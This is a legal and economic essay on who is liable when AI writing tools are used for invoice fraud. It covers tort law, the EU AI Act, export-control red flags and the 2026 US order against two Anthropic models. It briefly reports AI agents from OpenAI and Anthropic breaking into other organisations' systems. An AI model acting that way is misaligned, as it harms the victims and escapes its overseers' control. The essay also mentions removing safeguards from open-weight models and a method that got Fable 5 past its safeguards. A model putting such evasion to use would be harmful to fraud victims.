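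Both sides have a point, but their arguments are strongest for different kinds of harm. If a model gave criminals a rare and very dangerous ability, a court could reasonably call its release careless. But the ability to write a polite business email is common, and the developer could not remove it without making the model useless for correspondence, so the firm suing would struggle to propose a safer design.

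The firm's claim in variant D would therefore probably fail in the United States and England. The firm would have to establish that the developer owed a duty to a stranger, overcome the bar on recovering purely financial loss, and show that the fraudster could not have used another model. The developer could also argue that someone had altered the product, although the firm could cite *Lopez* in reply, since publishing a model's files makes its safeguards removable.

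The AI LEAD Act would help an individual victim. It has no exemption for open-weight models, and the developer escapes strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by a substantial modification. A change does not count as substantial if the developer could reasonably have anticipated it, and every developer of open-weight models can anticipate that people will remove safeguards. The victim would still have to prove that the released model was defective and unreasonably dangerous. The EU directive, by contrast, exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. That could protect a volunteer who publishes a model, but perhaps not a company that releases one as part of its business.

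Someone who strips a model of its safeguards and publishes the result has a weaker defense than the original developer. Under the AI LEAD Act, anyone who substantially modifies an AI system for others to use is also a developer. They removed the safeguards deliberately, so they can't blame the danger on an unexpected change by someone else. But they are often anonymous and may have no more money than the fraudster.

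## What the EU AI Act requires of developers before any fraud occurs

A lawsuit over a false invoice begins only after the money has gone, and the defrauded firm's claim can fail at many points. A legislator can avoid these difficulties by telling companies in advance what they must do and having a public agency check. The agency can act before anyone loses money, and it needn't show that a particular fraudulent email would have failed without the tool. But the legislator must decide beforehand which risks matter, careful and careless companies alike must pay to comply, and the victim receives nothing from a fine.

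The EU AI Act of 2024 is the most ambitious law of this kind. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Most of these duties have little to do with ordinary fraud.

### Roles under the Act

The Act has its own names for the parties:

| Party | Name in the Act | In the example case |
|---|---|---|
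| Developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | The company that trained the model |
| Deployer | Provider of an AI system, or "downstream provider" if the model is another company's | The company that sells the email assistant |
| User | Deployer, unless the use is personal and non-professional | The fraudster |

A company that builds an assistant on its own model is a provider twice over and has both sets of duties.

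Almost any model that writes good business letters probably counts as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) during training for models that can generate language. Training a model with about one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, typically takes that many. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

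The strictest rules for finished products apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, education or the courts. Writing business email is not listed as a high-risk use. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that under draft Commission guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A careless deployer could fall under these rules by accident, though the rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

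The Act also bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. The ban could cover a chatbot built to run romance scams. It fits an email assistant poorly, because the assistant writes a draft for a user, who then deceives the victim.

### What every developer must do

Article 53 imposes four duties on developers of general-purpose models, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*:

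- Keep technical documentation of the model, including how the developer trained and tested it and what the tests found, and give it to the authorities on request.
- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the content used for training.

The copyright policy and the training summary would not hinder a fraudster. The technical documentation would not directly hinder one either, because preparing it does not require the developer to change the model. It could later be used as a record of what the developer knew.

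Information for deployers is the most useful of the four. If a developer discloses that its model often writes scam emails on request, the deployer can add a filter or choose another model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the information must include the developer's acceptable use policy, which normally forbids fraud. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act barely specifies how detailed the account of a model's limitations must be. A developer could offer only general caveats, and a deployer would have few ways to insist on more.

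### Extra duties for the most powerful models

Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. Article 51 presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the threshold for a general-purpose model. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that the model will reach it, and may argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also place a model trained with fewer operations in this class.

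Article 55 requires these developers to:

- evaluate the model by current methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and intrusion.

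These duties could hinder fraudsters considerably if fraud counted as a systemic risk. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through products built on a model. Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawyers are unsure whether a risk must meet every part of this definition.

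Ordinary invoice fraud might meet the parts about impact and spread, because business email compromise costs victims billions a year and one model can serve thousands of products. It does not meet the part about advanced capabilities, because even a small model can write a polite notice of new bank details.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, leads to much the same answer. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter requires them to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence could apply if a fraudster used AI to break into many suppliers' mailboxes, but that risk doesn't cover the fraudulent letter that follows.

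Of the code's four risks, harmful manipulation comes closest to fraud. The code describes it as distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, which would not cover a fraud against a bookkeeper at a four-person firm. An AI agent that conducts thousands of romance scams at once fits better, and Gardhouse and colleagues list large-scale scams by agents among the misuses that the four risks capture. AI had its clearest advantage in the experiments on long conversations, which supports treating the two cases differently.

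Developers must also look for systemic risks beyond the four, so a developer could decide to include fraud. Measures against other risks, such as checks on who gets access to a model, may also catch some fraudsters. But large-scale invoice fraud involves a series of requests that each look innocent. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request and are much weaker when the harm comes from a series like this.

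It is unclear whether a developer would have to report a fraud as a serious incident. The European Commission applies the Act's definition for AI systems, which includes serious harm to property. A lawyer could argue that this covers stolen money. An opposing lawyer could argue that the phrase comes from product safety law and means physical damage, and that a model that writes a letter as requested has not malfunctioned. No published decision appears to settle the question.

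### Altered models and open models

Someone who modifies a model can become its provider and take on these duties. The Commission's basic test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical guide, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If training the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

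Retraining a model to stop it refusing requests usually takes a tiny fraction of the original training compute, far below the one-third threshold for becoming a provider. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result therefore normally has no duties as its provider, even though the change may matter more to fraudsters than a large and expensive improvement in the model's mathematics. The threshold is only indicative, and the Commission could still argue that removing safeguards had significantly altered the systemic risk, but that argument would be hard to make about fraud if fraud is not a systemic risk.

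The European Commission explains the threshold by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change the risk. This suggests that developers should anticipate small, common modifications, including the removal of safeguards, when they assess a powerful open-weight model before release.

Developers of open-source models need not provide the technical documentation or the information for deployers, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, which are the two duties with no bearing on fraud. The exemption has three main limits:

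- It never applies to a model with systemic risk.
- The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. A ban on commercial use, or a special licence for companies with very many users, disqualifies it. Proportionate restrictions for safety reasons do not.
- The developer must not charge for access, whether in money, through advertising or by collecting personal data for gain.

Many open-weight models therefore don't qualify. Losing the exemption would require their developers to write more documentation, but it wouldn't restore the safeguards in copies that people had already altered.

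### Telling people that AI wrote the text

Article 50 contains the duties that could affect someone who receives an email. Providers of systems that interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output in a form that computers can detect. Professional users must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, but not text that they send in a private email to a customer.

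These rules took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, according to an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). That deadline has passed. The other disclosure duties were not delayed.

An email assistant is exempt from marking when it only helps with standard editing or does not substantially change what the user wrote. Correcting the grammar of a finished letter would be exempt, but writing six sentences from a one-line request probably would not.

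Even a marked email would give the firm little protection. Honest suppliers use the same assistants, so knowing that AI wrote a message doesn't help the firm tell whether the bank details are genuine. Marks are also harder to preserve in plain text than in pictures, since a fraudster can reword or retype the message. OpenAI and more than 180 other organisations have signed a code of practice on marking, but 高 reports that OpenAI's marking methods have so far reached audio and that it plans to extend them to text.

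A mark would be more useful as evidence, because if it survived, it could show that AI wrote the email and perhaps identify the tool. The duty to tell people they are talking to AI could also help the target of a romance scam, provided the fraudster used a commercial service and couldn't switch the notice off.

### Powers, fines and their use so far

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties of model developers. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, restrict the model or have it withdrawn or recalled. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

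The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists cybersecurity, safety and copyright as the subjects of the requests.

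The next requests came after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models still in testing, because it exempts research. This dispute would seldom arise over fraud, since fraudsters use models already on the market.

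In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No fine or recall appears to have followed by early December, and none of the reported investigations concerns fraud. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission's requests covered "monitoring how models are used". This could still become relevant to fraud, because such monitoring is also how a company would find an account that sends false invoices.

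The AI Office has limited means to check the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

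If the company selling an email assistant uses another company's model, a national authority generally supervises the assistant. Many member states have been slow to prepare. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission which authority would serve as their single point of contact, 高 reports. The model's developer may therefore face an active regulator while the company that sells the assistant and holds the customer accounts faces little supervision.

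### What a victim can do with a breach

The Act gives the defrauded firm no right to damages. The firm can complain to the authorities, and deployers can complain about developers through a separate channel, but neither procedure returns any money. The Commission's guidelines also state that they do not apply to EU law on liability.

A breach could still help a claimant in a national court. In France, breaking a legal duty can amount to the fault that a claimant must prove. In Germany, the claim would depend on whether the duty was meant to protect people in the firm's position. The copyright and documentation duties clearly don't have that purpose. The marking duty is more likely to qualify, because a recital explaining it mentions fraud and impersonation. However, a court might decide that it protects public trust rather than the money of individual firms. The Act does not bind English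 courts, but they could treat its testing duties as evidence of what careful developers do.

The breach must also have caused the loss. A developer's failure to publish a training summary, for example, would not cause a firm to pay a false invoice. If a deployer failed to mark its emails, the defrauded firm would have to show that it or its email service would have noticed the mark and stopped the payment. If a developer failed to test its model, the firm would have to show that testing would have led to a safeguard, and that the safeguard would have stopped this fraudster.

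Obtaining evidence would be another obstacle, since the AI Office must keep the documents it receives confidential. The firm would need a disclosure order under national procedure. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have linked breaches of the Act to claims for damages. Without it, national courts must work out the link themselves.

A developer can also defend itself by arguing that it did everything the Act and the code required. A court should give that argument some weight on risks the rules address, such as cyberattacks, but very little on invoice fraud, because a developer could meet every duty without testing whether its model helps people who say they intend to commit fraud.

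### Should the Act cover ordinary fraud?

There are good reasons to leave ordinary fraud to other law. Fraud is already a crime throughout the EU. A general duty to prevent false invoices would push companies to read their customers' correspondence. Banks, which already have duties under EU payment rules, are better placed to check who owns an account. A small evaluation unit should also probably focus on risks that could harm very many people at once.

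Critics can argue that the Act leaves a gap where prevention would be practical. Gardhouse and colleagues find that it gives malicious misuse relatively little attention and puts its most specific duties on the developers of the largest models, while companies closer to the user have only general ones. Hardly any of those general duties apply to an email assistant that is not high-risk. The computing power used to train a model is also a poor guide to its usefulness for fraud, which depends more on whether its safeguards are intact and whether anyone monitors the accounts.

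The case for leaving fraud out is convincing for single messages that look innocent, but much weaker for an account that a bank or a victim has reported. Sellers could be required to accept such reports, examine the account and close it if the report is true. This would cost little and would not require anyone to read honest customers' letters. It would also establish a duty to act, which claims for damages often lack. The Act imposes no such requirement on the seller of an email assistant. Because the Act harmonises AI rules across the EU, it is uncertain how far a member state could add one.

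### The duties in the example case

In variant A, where the request looks innocent, only the marking duty relates to the email. The supplier's genuine notice would carry the same mark if the same assistant wrote it.

The Act is slightly more useful in variant B. Adversarial testing of a model above the 10²⁵ threshold could reveal that it helps users who state a fraudulent purpose, and the information the developer provides about the model's limitations might then warn the deployer. But Article 55 does not clearly oblige the developer to correct the fault if it concerns only ordinary fraud.

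Monitoring the account in variant C falls to the deployer, but the Act does not require the deployer to do it. A developer that follows the code must keep monitoring its model after release, but only for systemic risks, and 4,000 emails are far too few to count as one. If a bank reported the account and the deployer ignored the report, the deployer might be liable under national law even if it had not broken the AI Act.

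Variant D involves the fewest duties, even though the model has no safeguards left. The developer of a small open-source model has to produce only the copyright policy and the training summary. The developer of a very large one must also assess systemic risks before release, which should include the risk that people remove the safeguards. The person who removed them in Variant D used too little computing power to count as a provider. The fraudster is probably a "deployer" under the Act, but has no duty to tell the firm that AI wrote the email.

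## Export controls as a model for general-purpose AI

Export law has long required suppliers to ask what their customers are doing with their products. The EU AI Act does not require this of the seller of an email assistant. A machine tool that cuts engine parts can also cut missile parts, so governments have had to decide what its maker must know about a buyer before shipping it. Export lawyers use the term "dual-use" for goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. A writing tool is dual-use in the looser sense that it has both lawful and harmful uses.

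### Controlling the item or the customer

Export law uses two methods. One is to list items by technical properties, such as precision, speed or chemical composition. Exporters need a licence to send a listed item to certain destinations. The US list is the Commerce Control List, part of the Export Administration Regulations, and the EU's is in Annex I of Regulation 2021/821.

The other method is based on the customer and can apply to any item, however ordinary. Section 744.2 of Title 15 of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires a licence for most destinations if the exporter knows that the buyer will use the item, directly or indirectly, in certain nuclear activities. The Commerce Department can also privately notify a company in writing that a particular export now needs a licence. It has done so fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, according to Just Security's *Legal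 Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

Article 4 of the EU regulation similarly requires a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities have told the exporter that it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that is aware of such a use must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Article 5 extends this approach to surveillance technology that may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. Controls on end use can therefore protect individuals as well as national security, but neither article covers fraud.

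### Why a list does not work for fluent writing

Every dual-use item has a lawful use, so having one does not keep an item off a control list. But a list needs some measurable property that separates the items of concern from the rest. *Part 772*, the definitions section of the export regulations administered by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), shows how this can work for software. It defines "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to evade monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections, and then to extract data or run outside instructions. The definition excludes ordinary debugging software.

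No such property separates a model that writes false notices of new bank details from one that writes genuine notices, because both use the same ability, which almost every language model has. Computing power and model size would not work as substitutes, because a small model without safeguards gave criminals the most ready-to-use help in the UK tests. A list could cover tools specially designed for fraud, such as FraudGPT, but supplying those is already an offence under the Fraud Act 2006.

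### What an exporter must know

The customer-based method transfers better because it depends on what the supplier knows about the use. Under the US definition, knowledge of a circumstance includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Authorities can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning the facts.

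The export-control definition of "knowledge" is stricter than actual knowledge but less strict than negligence. BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed asking what a reasonable person would have known, and replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not". The current definition contains neither change.

The US guidance on knowing one's customer turns the definition into steps. BIS tells exporters to look for "red flags", which are abnormal circumstances suggesting an improper use, user or destination. If there are none, the exporter can normally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to investigate. If there are any, the exporter must make inquiries. If it finds no satisfactory explanation, it should either refuse the sale or give BIS the facts and wait. An exporter that goes ahead anyway risks being found to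 have known that the use, user or destination was improper.

The guidance also tells companies not to "self-blind", for example by instructing sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what a product is for. Avoiding bad news usually makes a violation worse. This partly answers the objection, which also arises in claims for aiding a fraud, that a knowledge test rewards companies for not looking. But the guidance only advises companies on how to act under the regulations and does not change them.

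### Red flags for a writing tool

Several of the official red flags have close equivalents for an email assistant.

| Red flag in the export guidance | Equivalent for an email assistant | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The product does not fit the buyer's business, as when a small bakery orders sophisticated lasers | One account writes payment notices in the names of many unrelated companies | A bookkeeping service writes for its clients |
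| The buyer gives evasive answers about the product's use | The account holder cannot show any authority to write for those companies | Client contracts are confidential |
| A new customer shares senior managers with a blacklisted company | A new account uses the same payment card as one closed for fraud | Two colleagues share a company card |

Red flags also include a user's statement that the message is for a fraud and a credible report from a bank or a victim. A request for a polite message about new bank details is not a red flag, and neither is poor English, which is a common reason for buying a writing tool.

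A sign of fraud is useful only if it is very rare among honest customers. In a hypothetical case, 100 of an assistant's million accounts belong to fraudsters, and a certain sign appears in 90 of those 100. If the sign also appears in 1% of honest accounts, companies that look for it would flag about 10,000 honest customers, and fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would be fraudulent. If it appears in only one in 100,000 honest accounts, they would flag about ten honest customers, and nine in ten flagged accounts would be fraudulent. Legislators should therefore name a few specific signs, not simply require companies to look for anything suspicious.

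In variant B, the user states the fraudulent purpose, so the request itself is the red flag. Because the assistant replies within seconds, an inquiry afterwards would come too late to stop the first email. The equivalent of refusing the sale is to have the software decline the request and pass the account to a member of staff, since the user may turn out to be a novelist or a security trainer.

The export guidance may also help when only software processed the request. Under the guidance, one employee's knowledge can count as the company's, and failing to set up procedures for bringing such knowledge to senior staff could be a form of self-blinding. By analogy, a deployer whose filter detects requests that state a fraudulent purpose but never reports them to anyone would be in a weak position to deny knowing about them. The analogy is imperfect because the guidance is about what employees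 know, and a filter that missed the request has detected nothing.

Variant C, where one account produces 4,000 emails in the names of many companies, resembles the bakery ordering lasers. Under an export-style rule, the deployer would have to pause the account and ask for an explanation. If the deployer resumed service without a good one, a court could treat it as having known about the fraud. That would supply the main element missing from the firm's claim that the deployer aided the fraud.

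However, exporters only have to act on red flags in information that reaches them. A deployer that bills by volume will see the 4,000 messages but may never extract the company names in them. A law based on this model would have to specify whether the deployer must check the messages for those names. Software could do this without a person reading any letters, and staff would need to look only at the flagged accounts.

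### The order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export law to restrict access to two general-purpose models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. The case concerned national security, not fraud, but it shows what can happen when a government applies export controls to an online service.

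Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The order barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

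Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government feared hostile actors could get around the safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that less capable models, including competitors', could find the same vulnerabilities.

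In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) sees two theories of control behind this dispute. Under the first, a government should act only if a model adds to what an adversary can already do. Under the second, a sensitive capability is enough to justify action, because nobody can take it back once it has spread. Hoefer thinks there are serious arguments for both but notes that the second could cover nearly every frontier model. The second theory is hard to defend for fraudulent letters, since the ability to generate them spread years ago.

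Lawyers disagreed about whether the government had the authority to make the order. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the authority plausible but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. A model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are the clearest case of controlled technology, but they stay on the company's servers when a customer sends a request. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law may not cover it.

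After Bloomberg published the letter, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* made more specific criticisms:

- The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to every foreign national and identified no such use.
- Giving technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But someone who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.
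- The regulations exempt some widely available software, which gave Anthropic a plausible defence.

The government could reply that a foreign competitor might train its own model on a huge number of Fable 5's answers, a technique called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts that this is enough, because the regulations on releases inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though people can reverse engineer that too with effort. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* is more sympathetic to the government. It argues that if officials believed foreigners could reach dangerous capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical questions later.

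No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a company that used the models, sued on 23 June but dropped its case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, contribute to standards for later models and report any malicious use it found to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

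The order was therefore a poor example of the customer-based method, even though it used a legal power designed for that method. It named two products and excluded people by nationality, regardless of how they used the models. A red-flag rule would have focused on particular users and their conduct.

### China's proposed controls

On 16 October 2026, China published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of banned and restricted exports. According to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026), the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for settings such as national defence. It could also restrict exports of models with at least two trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities.

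AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls cover running a restricted model overseas but not access through a programming interface. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. In June, by contrast, the US order cut off people who used the models online and never received a copy.

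The commerce ministry lists preventing misuse among its aims, but the proposal would hardly affect payment fraud. A model with about a billion parameters can write a business letter, and the proposal's size threshold is 2,000 times higher. A fraudster abroad could still use a Chinese model through its API. The proposal exempts published work, so it would not cover the open-weight model in variant D. Even without that exemption, an export ban could do little about copies already in circulation.

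### Checking customers without a licence

Licensing would work badly for writing tools. A government can review applications to export a few hundred specialised machines, but it can't review every subscription to an email assistant. It may also use its licensing power unpredictably. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes the June order as an abrupt, de facto licensing regime for frontier AI that gave the affected company no due process, and argues that Congress should set a proper framework.

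Export law also depends on borders and on particular dangers. If a fraudster in Ohio uses an American AI assistant to deceive a firm in Texas, nothing is exported. A scam compound in Myanmar does receive text from abroad, but an ordinary letter is not controlled technology and fraud is not a prohibited end use. Even where the rules apply, a company that breaks them pays the penalty to the state, not to the victim.

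Identity checks would burden mainly honest users. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out that the June order would have done far less damage if Anthropic had collected its users' nationalities. But the company would have had to ask everyone in advance, in case a government later wanted to exclude some of them. Fraudsters can often pass these checks with a stolen document or a forged one, which AI tools can now produce.

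Supporters of customer checks can reply that such checks don't require a licensing system. US banks must gather information about their customers to assess the risk of financial crime, according to JD Supra, but they do not ask the government's permission for each new account. Export officials already ask companies other than the exporter to watch for red flags. For example, BIS recommends that banks check their customers, and where appropriate their customers' customers, against lists of companies that have shipped sensitive goods to Russia.

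The reply is sound, but it matters which version of the duty a legislator borrows. Bank-style checks on everyone who opens an account would be excessive for a tool used mostly to write ordinary letters. Under the lighter version in the export guidance, a seller can trust its customers until a red flag appears, and must then ask questions. This version would require nothing in variant A, where the request looks innocent. A developer that supplies its model to other companies could require them by contract to do the same, without itself learning who their customers are.

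Under a duty of this kind, victims would still receive no compensation unless the law also let them sue a deployer that ignored a red flag. The duty would not apply to variant D, because someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer is not anyone's customer.

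## Dividing the loss among developer, deployer, user and bank

No set of duties will stop every fraudulent email, so the law must also decide who bears the remaining losses. Economists judge liability rules mainly by their effect on behaviour. A company that must pay for fraud has a reason to prevent it, so a good rule puts the losses on those who can prevent the most fraud for the least money.

### Which precautions are worth their cost

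In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand proposed a test for whether leaving it unattended was careless. An owner should take a precaution if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*):

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing 60,000 to a false invoice. Its expected loss is 60 a year, so a check that removes the risk is worth requiring if it costs 40 a year but not if it costs 100. A precaution that only reduces the risk should cost less than the resulting reduction in expected loss.

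Hand's formula applies to one defendant at a time, but often several parties could have prevented the same loss. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Courts rarely know the costs, so Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later suggested that courts look for the party best able to compare them and act on the result. A bank or an AI company that deals with thousands of cases can usually do this better than a firm that receives one false invoice in ten years.

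The following figures are invented. Fraudulent emails written with an email assistant cost victims 5 million a year, and three precautions are available:

- The developer can add a filter that stops 20% of the fraud and costs 0.8 million, including the value of honest requests it blocks by mistake.
- The deployer can check its customers' accounts, which stops 40% and costs 0.6 million.
- The bank can check whether the name on the receiving account matches the intended payee, which stops 60% and costs 1.5 million.

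Each precaution stops a fixed percentage of the fraud that reaches it. If the deployer's checks let through 3 million of fraud, for example, the bank's checks stop 60% of that and leave 1.2 million.

| Precautions | Fraud prevented (millions) | Cost (millions) | Net saving (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's filter | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Deployer's account checks | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
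| Bank's payee checks | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Filter and account checks | 2.60 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Filter and payee checks | 3.40 | 2.30 | 1.10 |
| Account checks and payee checks | 3.80 | 2.10 | 1.70 |
| All three | 4.04 | 2.90 | 1.14 |

Each precaution, used alone, costs less than the fraud it prevents. The deployer's precaution costs the least relative to the fraud it prevents, at 0.30 for every 1.00, compared with 0.50 for the bank's and 0.80 for the developer's. But the bank's checks save more overall because they stop more fraud, and combining the deployer's and the bank's precautions saves the most.

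With those two precautions in place, only 1.2 million of fraud remains. The filter would stop 20% of it, saving 0.24 million but costing 0.8 million. It would be worthwhile only if fraud before any precautions exceeded about 16.7 million a year.

A court that looked at the developer alone could therefore wrongly find it careless under Hand's formula for leaving out the filter, because the filter costs 0.8 million and prevents 1 million of fraud. If the deployer and the bank already take their own precautions, requiring the filter costs 0.56 million a year more than it saves.

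The result also depends on how much of the blocked fraud goes ahead by other means. If half of the fraud that the deployer blocks goes ahead with text from another tool, the account checks prevent only 20% of the fraud. Adding them to the bank's checks then costs 0.6 million and saves 0.4 million, so the best policy is to rely on the bank alone. The account checks are worth adding only if no more than a quarter of the blocked fraud comes back. The bank's checks are less vulnerable to this problem, because a fraudster who switches writing tools still needs an account to receive the money.

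Splitting every loss equally between the deployer and the bank would weaken their incentives so much that neither would add its checks to the other's. With the bank's checks in place, the deployer's checks would save 0.8 million in total, but the deployer would keep only 0.4 million of that and its checks would cost it 0.6 million. With the deployer's checks in place, the bank's checks would save the bank 0.9 million and cost it 1.5 million.

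A fault rule avoids this. A company that skips a worthwhile precaution pays for the extra fraud, which costs it more than the precaution would have. But a company that takes the precaution owes nothing, so the victims bear the 1.2 million that gets past both sets of checks.

### An economic model of liability for AI errors

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares making the developer of an AI system liable with making its operator liable. Its model covers AI errors, not deliberate misuse. The operator is a professional, such as a doctor, who asks the system whether a risky course of action is safe. The system may give a baseless answer. The operator can pay to check it, but checking doesn't catch every error.

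If the operator is liable, they check the system's answer whenever that is worthwhile. But the developer then has no reason to make the system more accurate, because customers can't see how much the developer has invested in accuracy and won't pay more for it. If the developer is liable, they invest in accuracy, but the operator makes worse decisions about checking and taking risks.

In the model, the better rule depends on how accurate the system already is. Operator liability can be better only if it leads the operator to check the system's answers, which happens at intermediate levels of accuracy. When the system is accurate enough to make checking unnecessary, developer liability is better because it still encourages improvement. Sharing liability between the two has some of the benefits of each rule, while holding neither liable combines the weaknesses of both.

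The case for operator liability doesn't carry over to a fraudulent user. A doctor wants to avoid harming the patient, but a fraudster wants the victim to lose money and often cannot pay damages. De Chiara and colleagues discuss a closer case from Hay and Spier (2005), who studied products whose users harm other people. In their analysis, making users solely liable works best if users can pay and everyone can see how much the manufacturer has invested in safety. If users can't pay in full, it may be desirable to hold the manufacturer liable for the rest.

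Hidden investment is still a problem, because a deployer that rents a model may be unable to tell how much work the developer has put into the model's safeguards. Making only the deployer liable would then give the developer little reason to improve them. Independent tests of safeguards would help, because deployers could choose safer models and pay less for the others.

### Sharing the 60,000 when the user is missing

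Suppose a court finds the user 80% responsible for the firm's loss, the deployer 15% and the developer 5%, and nobody can trace the user. The user's share is 48,000. The law can leave that share with the firm or split it three to one between the deployer and the developer, in proportion to their fault.

| | Share of fault | Each pays only its own share | User's share reallocated |
|---|---|---|---|
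| User | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Deployer | 15% | 9,000 | 45,000 |
| Developer | 5% | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| Total the firm recovers | | 12,000 | 60,000 |

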